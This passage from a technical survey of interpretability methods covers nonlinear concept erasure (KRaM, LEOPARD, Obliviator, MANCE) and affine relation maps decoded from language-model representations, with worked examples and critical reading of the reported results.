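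Both classes now produce r₁ half the time and r₂ and r₃ a quarter of the time each, so the output is independent of number. Someone who knew the number could identify the word from the output without error, so the output keeps the full H(X | Z), about 0.906 bits. With only two outputs, each produced half the time, it would keep 0.656 bits. The same construction works for any two finite distributions. Each class's probabilities are laid out along a line from 0 to 1, and every interval between boundaries becomes a separate output.

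The theorem also covers partial erasure. For each bit an eraser keeps beyond H(X | Z), it must reveal at least one bit about the concept. With four equally likely words, an eraser that keeps 1.5 of the 2 bits must reveal at least half a bit about grammatical number.

These proofs assume that the distributions are known. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* had to estimate them from samples for GloVe word vectors and OpenAI text embeddings. Its eraser leaked less gender and religion information than LEACE, INLP and two rate-distortion methods, but the paper measured that leakage with a classifier. The result on real embeddings therefore shows that the probes it tried did poorly, but doesn't prove that the erased embeddings are independent of the concept.

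### Spreading out each class

One of those rate-distortion methods is KRaM (kernelized rate-distortion maximizer), from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*. KRaM trains a neural network that takes a representation and returns an edited one of fixed length. Put n edited vectors with d components each into the rows of a matrix M. Their rate is

rate(M) = ½ log₂ det(I + c·MMᵀ), with c = d/(nε²)

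For Gaussian data, this measures the number of bits needed to store the vectors with an error of about ε. It is high when the vectors point in many different directions and low when they are alike.

The matrix MMᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of edited vectors. KRaM multiplies it, entry by entry, by a kernel matrix K:

rate(M | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + c·(MMᵀ ⊙ K))

KRaM's kernel matrix K compares the concept labels of examples, rather than their representations as in the previous section. For a categorical concept such as gender, an entry of K is 1 if two examples have the same label and 0 if they don't. For a continuous concept, it is a Gaussian function of the distance between the labels. KRaM's network works directly on ordinary vectors, so the method doesn't require finding a pre-image.

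When its entries are 0 and 1, K removes the inner products between classes, and the formula becomes a sum of one rate per class. Training raises this sum, which pushes examples with the same label apart. A penalty keeps the total rate, computed without K, close to its original value. Because the total rate cannot grow much, each class can spread only into directions that the other class already occupies, so the classes mix.

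The table works this out for four vectors in two dimensions, with ε² = ½, so that c is 1.

| Arrangement | Plurals | Singulars | Total rate | Rate with K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Mixed | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1.58 | 2 |
| Mixed, singulars reversed | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 1.58 | 2 |

Going from the first row to the second raises the rate with K to its maximum, leaves the total rate unchanged and hides the label completely. Without the penalty, both classes could spread out and a curved boundary could still separate them. Minimising the total rate would push all the vectors together and destroy the other information they carry.

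However, the third row has the same rates as the second, and a linear probe that adds the two components separates the third row's classes perfectly. Reversing every vector in one class never changes either rate, because the rates depend only on inner products within classes and on sums of the matrices xxᵀ. Even a perfect score on KRaM's objective therefore doesn't prove linear guardedness, let alone independence, so the evidence that KRaM erases a concept has to come from probes.

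A neural-network probe recovered gender from GloVe vectors with 100 per cent accuracy before the edit and 52.6 per cent afterwards. The edit also damaged the vectors, lowering their correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.70 to 0.48. The half of the dataset nearest to each word before the edit had an overlap of 0.65 with the nearest half afterwards, where random vectors would give 0.5. On tweets, accuracy at predicting the writer's dialect fell from 87.7 to 54.0 per cent, and accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 75.5 to 72.4 per cent.

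KRaM can also erase numerical concepts, but less completely. In a dataset on crime in American communities, it raised the mean squared error in predicting the African-American share of the population from 0.030 to 0.104. Predicting from random vectors gave an error of 0.251, though a network fitted to random vectors may do worse than a constant guess. In the three-dimensional test data of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, KRaM's outputs collapsed into a small region, a collapse that the penalty on the total rate should have prevented.

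### Matching whole distributions

Two erasers from 2025 use objectives that are zero only if the edited vectors are independent of the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces one of them, LEOPARD, which compares the two classes' distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the classes' average features in a kernel's feature space. LEOPARD's Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. Unlike kernelized erasure, LEOPARD edits the vectors themselves and uses the kernel features only to measure the result.

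The edit is an orthogonal projection whose rank r, the number of dimensions it keeps, the user chooses. Training adjusts an r-column matrix U to lower

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²

where the first term keeps UUᵀ close to a projection. A final step replaces UUᵀ with the nearest true projection.

This objective handles the example where the label is the sign of x₁x₂, because keeping only x₁ makes the two distributions match exactly. But projections fail when, for example, one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 2, both centred at zero. The two classes' spread differs along every line, so the only projection that hides the class deletes both dimensions. Dividing each vector by its length would hide the class and preserve the angle, but that edit is nonlinear.

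A small MMD doesn't guarantee equal means, so a cascaded version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. The table gives Saillenfest and Lemberger's test results, including those for their reimplementations of KRaM and of FaRM, an earlier rate-distortion method. Accuracies are percentages from neural-network probes. LEOPARD kept 125 dimensions of the word vectors, 50 of the biography vectors and 15 of the tweet vectors.

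| Method | Word vectors: gender | Word vectors: similarity correlation | Biographies: gender | Biographies: profession | Tweets: dialect | Tweets: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100.0 | 0.70 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 0.57 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 0.58 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 51.8 | 0.64 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
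| Chance | 50.0 | – | 53.5 | – | 50.0 | – |

LEOPARD had to remove 718 of 768 dimensions to bring gender accuracy on the biographies close to chance, and this lowered profession accuracy by about 26 points. With 150 dimensions, gender accuracy was 55.9 per cent and profession accuracy 65.5. Saillenfest and Lemberger claim state-of-the-art results on many benchmarks, but they acknowledge that LEOPARD did not beat the other methods on the tweets. They also measured description length, which shows how hard it is for a probe to learn the concept. By that measure, FaRM and KRaM hid gender in the biographies better than LEOPARD did, even though the probe's final accuracy was higher with both than with LEOPARD.

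Training makes the MMD small only on samples, so these results also rely on probes, all of them neural networks from one standard software library. Akbari and colleagues tested more thoroughly, training several kinds of nonlinear classifier on each edited dataset and reporting whichever recovered the concept best. With the best earlier method in each comparison, accuracy was still 8 to 12 points above chance on BERT's original representations and 12 to 14 points above chance on fine-tuned ones. The earlier methods included KRaM and FaRM but not LEOPARD.

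Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is the squared size of the cross-covariance between kernel features of the edited vector and kernel features of the label. With characteristic kernels, an HSIC of zero implies independence, which is much stronger than linear guardedness. Obliviator trains a network to lower

HSIC(R, Z) − τ·HSIC(R, Y)

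together with similar terms that reward dependence on the original vector and on the input to the current round. The weight τ sets the importance of the task, and the method can do without task labels.

HSIC sums many kinds of dependence into one number, so training can lose a weak but useful dependence. After each round, Obliviator therefore searches for functions of the edited vectors that vary strongly with the task and the original vectors but have zero covariance with the concept's features. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

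Obliviator brought all the probes close to chance on the three datasets in the main comparison. This is better evidence of erasure than a result from one probe, but it doesn't prove that the concept is gone. HSIC is estimated from a sample, and Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence is smooth. A classifier could still recover the concept from very fine differences between the classes that both the objective and the probes miss.

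The accuracy lost to erasure varied with the model. Using profession labels, Obliviator removed gender from DeepSeek's representations of the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. A better model can reduce the loss, but the association between the labels sets a limit that no model can exceed.

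They also varied the association between dialect and sentiment in the tweets, and found that erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more when the association was stronger. They attribute this to biased estimates of HSIC, but perfect estimates would give a similar pattern. When dialect and sentiment agree for 80 per cent of tweets, β is 0.6, so a representation independent of dialect allows at most 70 per cent accuracy on sentiment in data with the same association.

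### Staying close to natural representations

None of these objectives restricts where the edited vectors end up. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that the vectors a model computes for natural inputs lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. They propose that edits along this surface damage other concepts less than equally effective edits that leave it. MANCE (manifold aware concept erasure) therefore estimates the surface near each vector and moves the vector only along the estimated surface.

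The method trains a neural-network probe to predict the concept and then repeats these steps for each vector x, retraining the probe every eight rounds:

1. Find the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they vary. These directions span a flat approximation of the surface near x.
2. Compute the gradient of the probe's prediction with respect to x and project it onto this flat approximation. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, then rescale the result to a vector u of length 1.
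3. Replace x with x − λ(u·x)u. Choose λ so that x moves by one tenth of its average distance to its neighbours, unless this would need a λ above 64.

Suppose the neighbours of x = (2, 1) vary only along the first component and lie 1.5 away on average. If the gradient points along (0.6, 0.8), the projection removes its second component, so u is (1, 0). The move has length 0.15 and gives (1.85, 1). A step along the full gradient would also have changed the second component, which does not vary among natural representations near x.

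Reversing u doesn't change the update, so the gradient selects a line but doesn't determine which way x moves along it. The formula moves x's component along that line towards zero, and past zero if λ is greater than 1. As the earlier example of a shifted component showed, zero has no special meaning in a network, so the published formula doesn't guarantee that a step lowers the probe's confidence.

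Two variants first remove differences that have simple formulas. MANCE⁺ begins with LEACE. MANCE⁺⁺ also begins with LEACE, then deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. This is a much smaller edit than MiMiC's, which matches the full covariance. Deleting two directions loses little in the models tested, whose representations have at least 768 dimensions, but it can remove more than necessary. In the example where the label is the sign of x₁x₂, it would remove both dimensions, although removing x₂ is enough.

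Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. Of these, 39 pair each of 13 language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) with each of three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The other 80 use photographs of faces, and each of 40 attributes is erased in two settings that differ in which other attributes should be preserved. They measured damage as the fall in accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when erasing gender. For each method and limit on damage, they report the edit that brought a new probe closest to chance.

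The table covers the language models. Leakage is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, in percentage points. It is averaged over the settings in which the method stayed within the limit. The fractions show how many of those settings were at chance. IGBP repeatedly trains a neural probe and moves the vectors to the probe's decision boundary.

| Method | Leakage, damage up to 1 point | At chance | Leakage, damage up to 5 points | At chance |
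|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5/38 | 18.6 | 5/39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7/38 | 13.7 | 8/39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4/37 | 9.4 | 4/38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13/39 | 4.0 | 13/39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13/35 | 1.8 | 24/39 |
| MANCE⁺ | 1.4 | 23/38 | 0.7 | 29/39 |
| MANCE⁺⁺ | 1.6 | 19/33 | 0.0 | 34/38 |

Avitan and colleagues claim that MANCE⁺⁺ gives the best results to date on nonlinear concept erasure. But at the strictest limit, MANCE⁺ leaked less and reached chance in more settings. The figures for Obliviator are also uncertain, because another table in *MANCE* lists it as within the one-point limit in 13 settings rather than all 39, with no leakage in those 13.

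Most of the improvement came from gender and safety. For sycophancy, LEACE and the deletion of two directions were enough to reduce the probe's accuracy to chance. For gender, these steps left 14.8 points of leakage, which the rest of the procedure reduced to 1.0. MANCE⁺⁺ reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 models while lowering profession accuracy by at most five points. Obliviator did not do so in any of them.

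Erasing a concept without damaging others strongly associated with it remained difficult. On the photographs, when the controls were the five attributes most correlated with the target, MANCE⁺⁺ kept damage within one point for only 19 of 40 attributes, and Obliviator for 2. LEACE, INLP and IGBP stayed within this limit far more often, but left 4 to 7 points of leakage.

To test whether the surface constraint explains the results, Avitan and colleagues removed it and gave every vector the same λ of 29.31, the average from MANCE⁺⁺. This version left 5.7 to 10 points of leakage and exceeded the damage limits more often. But the comparison changed the step size as well as the constraint. MANCE uses a large λ when the component along u is small, so the vector still moves only a short distance. If the unconstrained version uses the same update formula, a λ of 29.31 would turn a component of 2 into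 about −57. Its poor results may therefore come from huge steps, so they are weak evidence for the assumption about the surface.

Avitan and colleagues selected each method's best edit by its results on the test data, which also favours methods with many rounds: MANCE has 60 rounds to choose from, while LEACE has one. This selection can make leakage look closer to chance than it would be on fresh data, although it can hardly explain a gap of 17 points.

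Avitan and colleagues state that their results are measurements with a fixed probe, not guarantees. That probe had 128 hidden units and trained for 200 steps. The probes that MANCE uses to erase the concept have 512 hidden units and train for 800 steps, so the final test used a weaker probe than the ones MANCE had already edited the vectors to defeat. Training several kinds of classifier and reporting the most successful, as Akbari and colleagues do, would have been a harder test.

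## Relations between words as affine maps

A relation map takes the vector of one thing, such as a musician, to the vector of another, such as an instrument, whereas the methods in the previous sections edit a vector in place. In 2000, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed linear relational embedding, which represents each concept by a vector and each relation by a matrix. Multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix should give roughly the object's vector.

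Many subjects of a relation can share an object, as two trumpeters share the trumpet, so a map from subjects to objects must be able to send different vectors to the same one. A matrix can do this, but a fixed shift can't. Suppose (3, 1) and (3, −2) represent the two trumpeters. Any shift leaves them as far apart as before, but the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) sends both to (3, 0).

Later researchers added a shift to the matrix, which makes the map affine. Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors so that a matrix could represent each relation. Language models aren't trained this way, but Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that an affine map approximates how they compute some relations.

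### Deriving the map from the model

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters released in 2021, continues with "trumpet". Let s be the middle-layer vector at the last token of the name. By that layer, the model has added facts about Miles Davis to the vector, such as his instrument and his birthplace. Let o be the last-layer vector at "the", from which the model decodes "trumpet". The layers in between compute some function

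o = F(s, c)

where c is the rest of the prompt. F contains many nonlinear steps, but near any one subject s₀ it is close to its first-order Taylor approximation:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each component of o with respect to each component of s. Multiplying out gives an affine map with matrix J and shift F(s₀, c) − Js₀.

This map is sure to be accurate only near Miles Davis. To get one that works for musicians in general, Hernandez and colleagues average over eight subjects:

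W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

The map Ws + b is the linear relational embedding (LRE) of the relation. Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven subjects and their instruments, so that GPT-J names an instrument rather than something else that could follow "plays the". The averaging assumes that F differs from an affine map only by errors in value and slope that cancel out across subjects.

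Eight examples can be enough because each Jacobian contains the derivatives in all directions. In GPT-J, each Jacobian has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million. A regression fitted to eight pairs of s and o gives no information about directions in which the eight subjects don't differ. For most relations, results stopped improving much after five examples.

### How a nonlinear network can contain a linear map

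In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) construct a small network that makes it less surprising that relations can be affine maps. Each subject's vector contains a code for each of its attributes, and a feed-forward block selects the code that matches the relation.

Suppose there are two attributes. The first component x₁ is 1 for trumpeters and −1 for guitarists, and x₂ is 1 for people born in America and −1 for people born in Britain. Write relu(z) for the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When the prompt asks for the instrument, the block computes

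relu(x₁) − relu(−x₁) + relu(x₂ − 2) − relu(−x₂ − 2)

The first two terms always add up to x₁. The last two are zero, because x₂ is never above 2 or below −2. When the prompt asks for the birthplace, the block subtracts 2 in the x₁ terms instead, and the output is x₂. The block is nonlinear because the relation determines which terms it switches off. But once the relation is fixed, the output is a linear function of the subject, and the Jacobian for the instrument is (1, 0).

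Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions in such vectors needs to grow only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. They also trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With enough dimensions, a separate linear map for each relation could recover the answers from the learned subject vectors almost perfectly. They then invented new facts, calculated subject vectors to encode them, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The network answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, so it had learned to select attributes rather than memorise individual facts. This is good evidence about one-layer networks and random facts, but models like GPT-J have many layers and may store some facts differently.

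### Faithfulness and the scale factor

Hernandez and colleagues measure an LRE's faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same first token of the object.

The averaged map systematically underestimates the differences between subjects. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues compared the true change in F between two subjects with the change that W predicts. The true change was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times as large.

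A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let F(s) = tanh(1.5s), an S-shaped curve, with two subjects at −1 and 1. The slope at each subject is about 0.27, but the average slope between them is 0.905, because F rises from −0.905 to 0.905 over a distance of 2. The curve is flat near the subjects and steep in between, so the local slopes understate the change in F from one subject to the other by a factor of 3.3. Gupta and colleagues saw a response of this kind when they moved the representation of a weekday around its ring. Hernandez and colleagues point to another cause, layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size and so prevents the model from passing on changes in scale.

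Their remedy is to multiply the matrix by a constant:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

In the example, b is zero by symmetry, and β = 3.3 makes the line pass through both points. The GPT-J experiments use β = 2.25 for every relation. Average faithfulness was 43 per cent with β = 1 and 59 per cent with β = 2.25. With β = 0, the map gives every subject the same answer, but faithfulness was still 17 per cent because some objects are very common.

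### Results on 47 relations

The dataset that Hernandez and colleagues assembled has since become the standard test for relation maps.

| Category | Relations | Example | Subject–object pairs | Pairs GPT-J gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | Company → CEO | 9,696 | 4,652 |
| Commonsense | 8 | Fruit → outside colour | 374 | 219 |
| Linguistic | 6 | Adjective → superlative | 806 | 507 |
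| Bias | 7 | Occupation → gender | 213 | 96 |

They tested the maps only on pairs that GPT-J gets right, so in their results the model's answer is also the correct one.

The LRE was faithful for a majority of subjects in 48 per cent of the relations. Faithfulness was about 92 per cent for superlatives, 85 per cent for capital cities and 79 per cent for athletes' sports, but only about 44 per cent for people's occupations. Rewording the prompt changed these figures very little.

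Hernandez and colleagues found that the LRE was more faithful than all the simpler linear methods they tested. Adding only a fixed shift to s did worse, which confirms that the matrix matters. An LRE computed from the subject's initial embedding also did worse, so the map depends on information that the early layers add and not just on the name.

The clearest failures were relations whose objects are names of people or companies. For company CEOs, no method was more than 6 per cent faithful, although GPT-J names many of them correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. But the regression they tried was fitted to only eight examples, so its failure is weak evidence against a linear map.

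Faithfulness also depends on the layer. For the relation between athletes and their sports, it was high from layer 7 to layer 17 and then collapsed. It did not collapse when the sport directly followed the name, as in "Lionel Messi soccer". This fits the idea that later layers at the subject's position lose facts about the subject as they compute a prediction of the next word, which is the sport in this shortened prompt but "plays" in the ordinary one.

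### Editing a subject

If the LRE describes how the model gets from subject to object, its inverse should show how to change the subject to get another object. Suppose Miles Davis has vector s and output o, and Cat Stevens, for whom the model predicts "guitar", has s′ and o′. Subtracting one LRE equation from the other removes b:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

so the required change in the subject is

Δs = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o)

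Inverting W directly works badly because it magnifies errors in directions that W shrinks. Suppose W multiplies the first component by 2 and the second by 0.01, and o′ − o is (4, 0.1), where the 0.1 is only approximation error. With β = 1, the full inverse gives Δs = (2, 10), where the 10 comes entirely from that error. Hernandez and colleagues instead use a low-rank pseudo-inverse, which keeps only the directions that W stretches most. In this example, keeping one direction gives Δs = (2, 0). In GPT-J, edits improved as the rank rose to about 256, then got worse. Ravfogel and colleagues also had to discard the weakest directions when they edited their one-layer networks.

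Hernandez and colleagues also found that the edits worked better without the factor 1/β, so their edits on GPT-J are 2.25 times as long as the LRE implies.

The causality score is the share of edits that make the first token of the new object the model's top prediction. It averaged 81 per cent, well above the average faithfulness, and the edits worked about as well as replacing s with the other subject's vector. Editing is an easier test in one respect, because the shift b cancels out, so an LRE with a poor shift can still give a good edit. Applying the same inverse to a single object gives a linear relational concept, a direction that can serve as a probe.

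Across relations, faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J. This somewhat overstates how well they agree, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank that gave the best causality score, and then chose β to make the two measures agree as closely as possible. The correlation was 0.58 with β = 1, and 0.74 with β = 2.25 but the layer and rank tuned for faithfulness.

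### The attribute lens

An LRE can also reveal information in a vector that doesn't appear in the model's output. The attribute lens applies the LRE for some relation to one of the model's internal vectors and decodes the result into words. For example, in the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sports and a lens for universities extract different facts about Bradley, a senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

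Hernandez and colleagues tested the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J give a false answer. One kind stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence again. The other stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. Without these distractions, GPT-J would have given the correct answer. They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, here "England", in 11,891 prompts of each kind.

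| Prompt | Correct answer ranked first by the model | Ranked first by the lens | In the model's top three | In the lens's top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat it | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

So the vector for "England" usually still encodes London when the model is about to write "Oslo". The fact is available at the subject's position, but the model copies its answer from elsewhere in the prompt, so this doesn't show that the model represents its answer as false. The lens also works only for relations with a faithful LRE, and the relation between companies and their CEOs doesn't have one.

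### Maps that share a property

Hernandez and colleagues studied each relation separately. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) compared the maps by applying each one to the subjects of every other relation. A map for "occupation → gender" that captured only that relation should fail when applied to university degrees.

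The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable. Each was right about 65 per cent of the time on any of the three relations. Maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit could also replace each other, although both were right only about 30 per cent of the time. In an extended dataset of 79 relations, relations with a country as the object formed one group and antonyms formed another. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country connected with something, rather than specific relations.

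Some of the overlap has little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Another group of maps linked computer chips to their makers and theorems to the mathematicians they are named after. These maps seem to do little more than copy the answer, which is often part of the subject's name.

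Christ and colleagues also found that the maps compress well. Storing 47 separate matrices for GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers. They trained a tensor network, a small set of shared arrays that turns a vector for the relation into that relation's matrix. With fewer than a million numbers, it reproduced the correct objects more often than the Jacobian maps, which averaged 41 per cent. (They score maps against the correct object and not the model's answer, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues.)

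The compressed maps did less well on subjects they hadn't seen in training. On the extended dataset, they predicted the right object for 42 per cent of new subjects, compared with 30 per cent for always guessing the most common object. They worked for a new relation only when the training data contained a relation so similar that its map would have done just as well.

Arithmetic was an exception. After training on some operations, such as "number plus 6", the network produced maps for new operations that gave the right answer 96 per cent of the time. These maps must have captured more than a broad property, because the answers to 13 + 6 and 13 − 3 are both numbers, and a map that extracted only "a number connected with 13" would not distinguish between them. Maps for specific relations can therefore exist, at least where the relations form a regular family.

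### What the matrix and the shift contribute

Capitals and largest cities are harder to reconcile with the property interpretation, because both are cities in a country. A map that extracted only "a city connected with Canada" couldn't distinguish Ottawa from Toronto. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) exchanged parts between two LREs to test how an LRE makes this distinction.

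One experiment used Olmo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The LRE for capitals gave the correct answer for 12 of the 22 countries. Its score was still 12 when it kept its shift but used the matrix from the LRE for largest cities. Using the capitals matrix in the LRE for largest cities reduced that LRE's correct answers from 12 to 8. Neither shift alone produced any correct answers. For 24 athletes, exchanging matrices between the LREs for sport and playing position also made little difference.

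So the shift seems to contain most of what distinguishes the two relations, while the matrix supplies facts about the subject that are relevant to both. The invented scores below show how the two parts could combine. The model outputs the token with the highest total.

| Token | From the matrix, for Canada | Shift for capitals | Shift for largest cities | Total, capital | Total, largest city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
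| Ottawa | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Toronto | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Canberra | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The matrix favours Canadian cities and the shift favours capitals, and only the sum singles out Ottawa.

This supports the property interpretation for the matrix but not for the whole LRE. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from two pairs of relations in one model. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the scale factor after looking at earlier results for many of the same subjects. The mother and father relations would have made a stricter test because the answers to both are people's names, but their LREs almost never gave the correct name.

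### Predicting which relations are decodable

If an LRE's matrix mostly extracts facts that are already prominent in the subject's vector, the LRE's faithfulness should be predictable without using the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with what they call an entity lens. To study a country, they compute Jacobians for eight other countries on the neutral prompt "[country] is known for". They subtract each of those countries' vectors from the studied country's vector, multiply each difference by the corresponding Jacobian, and average the results. Decoding the average ranks all tokens, and for Russia, "vodka" and "Kremlin" rank high.

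Across 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B, how high the lens ranks the model's answer correlates with faithfulness at 0.74.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Median rank of the model's answer in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| City → country | 89% | 3 |
| Country → capital | 88% | 7 |
| Athlete → sport | 95% | 17 |
| Landmark → continent | 92% | 270 |
| Person → father | 7% | 5,100 |
| Person → university | 59% | 24,000 |
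| Company → CEO | 5% | 32,000 |

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability depends largely on what the subject's representation already contains, rather than on the relation. Although the lens doesn't use the relation, the score still depends on it, because it ranks the answer the model gives when asked about that relation. The method therefore can't predict faithfulness for a relation without first running the model on it.

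The number of possible answers explains some of the exceptions. There are so few continents that an LRE can often pick the right one even if the landmark's vector doesn't make it prominent. In contrast, the relations that ask for a father's or CEO's name have hundreds of possible answers, and each answer usually belongs to only one subject.

Universities are an exception because faithfulness counts only the first token, and Olmo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE that always produced "University" would count as faithful for more than half of them without identifying a single institution. Similarly, two relations whose answers are years first appeared to be 100 per cent faithful because the first token was just a space. Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, which raised the correlation over all 28 relations from 0.42 to 0.74. The older results on the same dataset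 also rely on first tokens, so some relations probably look more decodable than they are.

The prediction was weaker in six other models, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.69. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's vector as if it came from the last layer predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens did. Results also depended on prompt details. In Qwen3 8B, adding a blank line before the neutral prompt raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66.

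The choice of comparison subjects matters too. When Rohweder and colleagues compared French speakers with eight other French speakers, the subtraction removed what all the speakers had in common, and the median rank of "French" worsened from 47 to 665. A version of the lens without the subtraction avoids this problem. Its correlation in Olmo was 0.77.

LRE faithfulness also correlates with how often the object occurs in the training text. In Olmo's training documents, the correlation was 0.57 for the object's frequency and 0.46 for the number of documents containing both subject and object. An earlier study by Merullo and colleagues had also found LREs to be more faithful when subject and object often appear together. Frequent mention may make a fact prominent in the subject's vector, but these correlations can't establish that.

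### Training a map instead

Ravfogel and colleagues returned to the relations that real models encode, but trained their maps on hundreds of examples. Each map takes a subject's vector to the output vector of the correct object's first token, the vector the model uses to score that token. They covered 42 relations involving people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in five models, and tested the maps on subjects left out of training.

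They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct token comes first, ½ when it comes second, and so on. At the best layer, it was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. They had compiled these facts with the language model Claude, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a collection that matches Wikipedia text with database entries. There the correct token came first for 53 to 55 per cent of subjects, compared with 14 to 18 per cent when always guessing the most common answer.

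Ravfogel and colleagues present this as linear encoding that the Jacobian method missed. They may be right, but they didn't test company CEOs or people's parents, the relations on which the LRE did worst, so nobody has yet shown that a trained map succeeds on those. The test would also be unusually hard for CEOs, because most of the names the map had to produce would be absent from its training data.

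The more important difference is that a Jacobian measures how the model's output responds to small changes in the subject's vector, whereas training searches for any affine map from the vector to the answer. If the curve in the earlier example is made steeper, so that F(s) = tanh(5s), the two subjects at −1 and 1 have outputs very close to −1 and 1, and training easily finds the line F = s. But the slope at each subject is only about 0.0009, so β would have to be about 1,100 to make up for it. Both results are correct, because the vector encodes the answer linearly but the model's output jumps sharply between two nearly constant values.

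Like any probe, a trained map can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's computation. For example, it might predict people's native language from the style of their names, even if the model used some other part of the vector to answer. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed by intervention that their one-layer networks use the linear code, but they have only probe results for the pretrained models. The edits by Hernandez and colleagues are stronger evidence of use because they changed the model's answers.

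### Reproducing the model's own answers

The trained maps above also differ from LREs in their target, since they learn from correct answers. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences by training a map on the model's own answers instead.

| Work | Source of the map | What the map should reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Jacobians at eight subjects | The model's answer |
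| Christ and colleagues | Training | The correct answer |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Training | The correct answer |
| Valer and colleagues | Training | The model's probabilities for a few possible answers |

Valer and colleagues used whole sentences as subjects. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B which language a sentence is in, what tense it has, whether it is subjective, and whether it is true. They recorded the probability each model gave to each permitted answer, such as "past", "present" and "future" for tense. Then they trained an affine map, followed by a softmax, to predict these probabilities from the vector of the sentence without the question.

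They measured agreement with the model's most likely answer by the F1 score, which is 1 when agreement is perfect. In the middle layers, the score was above 0.90 for tense and truth in both models. For language, it was 0.98 in Llama but only 0.62 in Gemma. The task allowed at most 20 answers, which makes it much easier than finding a name in the whole vocabulary.

The subjectivity results for Llama show why it matters what the map is trained to predict. The model's answers had an F1 score of 0.63 against the human labels, no better than the 0.64 from always guessing the more common label. Yet the map predicted those answers with a score of 0.88. A map trained on the correct labels would instead have tested whether the vector contains information that the model fails to use.

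Valer and colleagues also computed LREs for the same questions. These did about as well as the trained maps on truth but failed on the other three. This suggests that the Jacobian method misses some of the linear structure in the model's own answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the LREs needed a different prompt, and with that prompt the models sometimes gave nearly the same answer to everything. Gemma, for instance, tended to identify sentences as Arabic or Swahili.

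Language and tense were already easy to predict in the early layers, while subjectivity and truth were clearest in Llama's middle layers. Rewording the truth question, for example from "true or false" to "valid or invalid", hardly affected the results in Llama but changed them considerably in Gemma, especially in the early layers.

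## Finding concept directions by inverting a relation map

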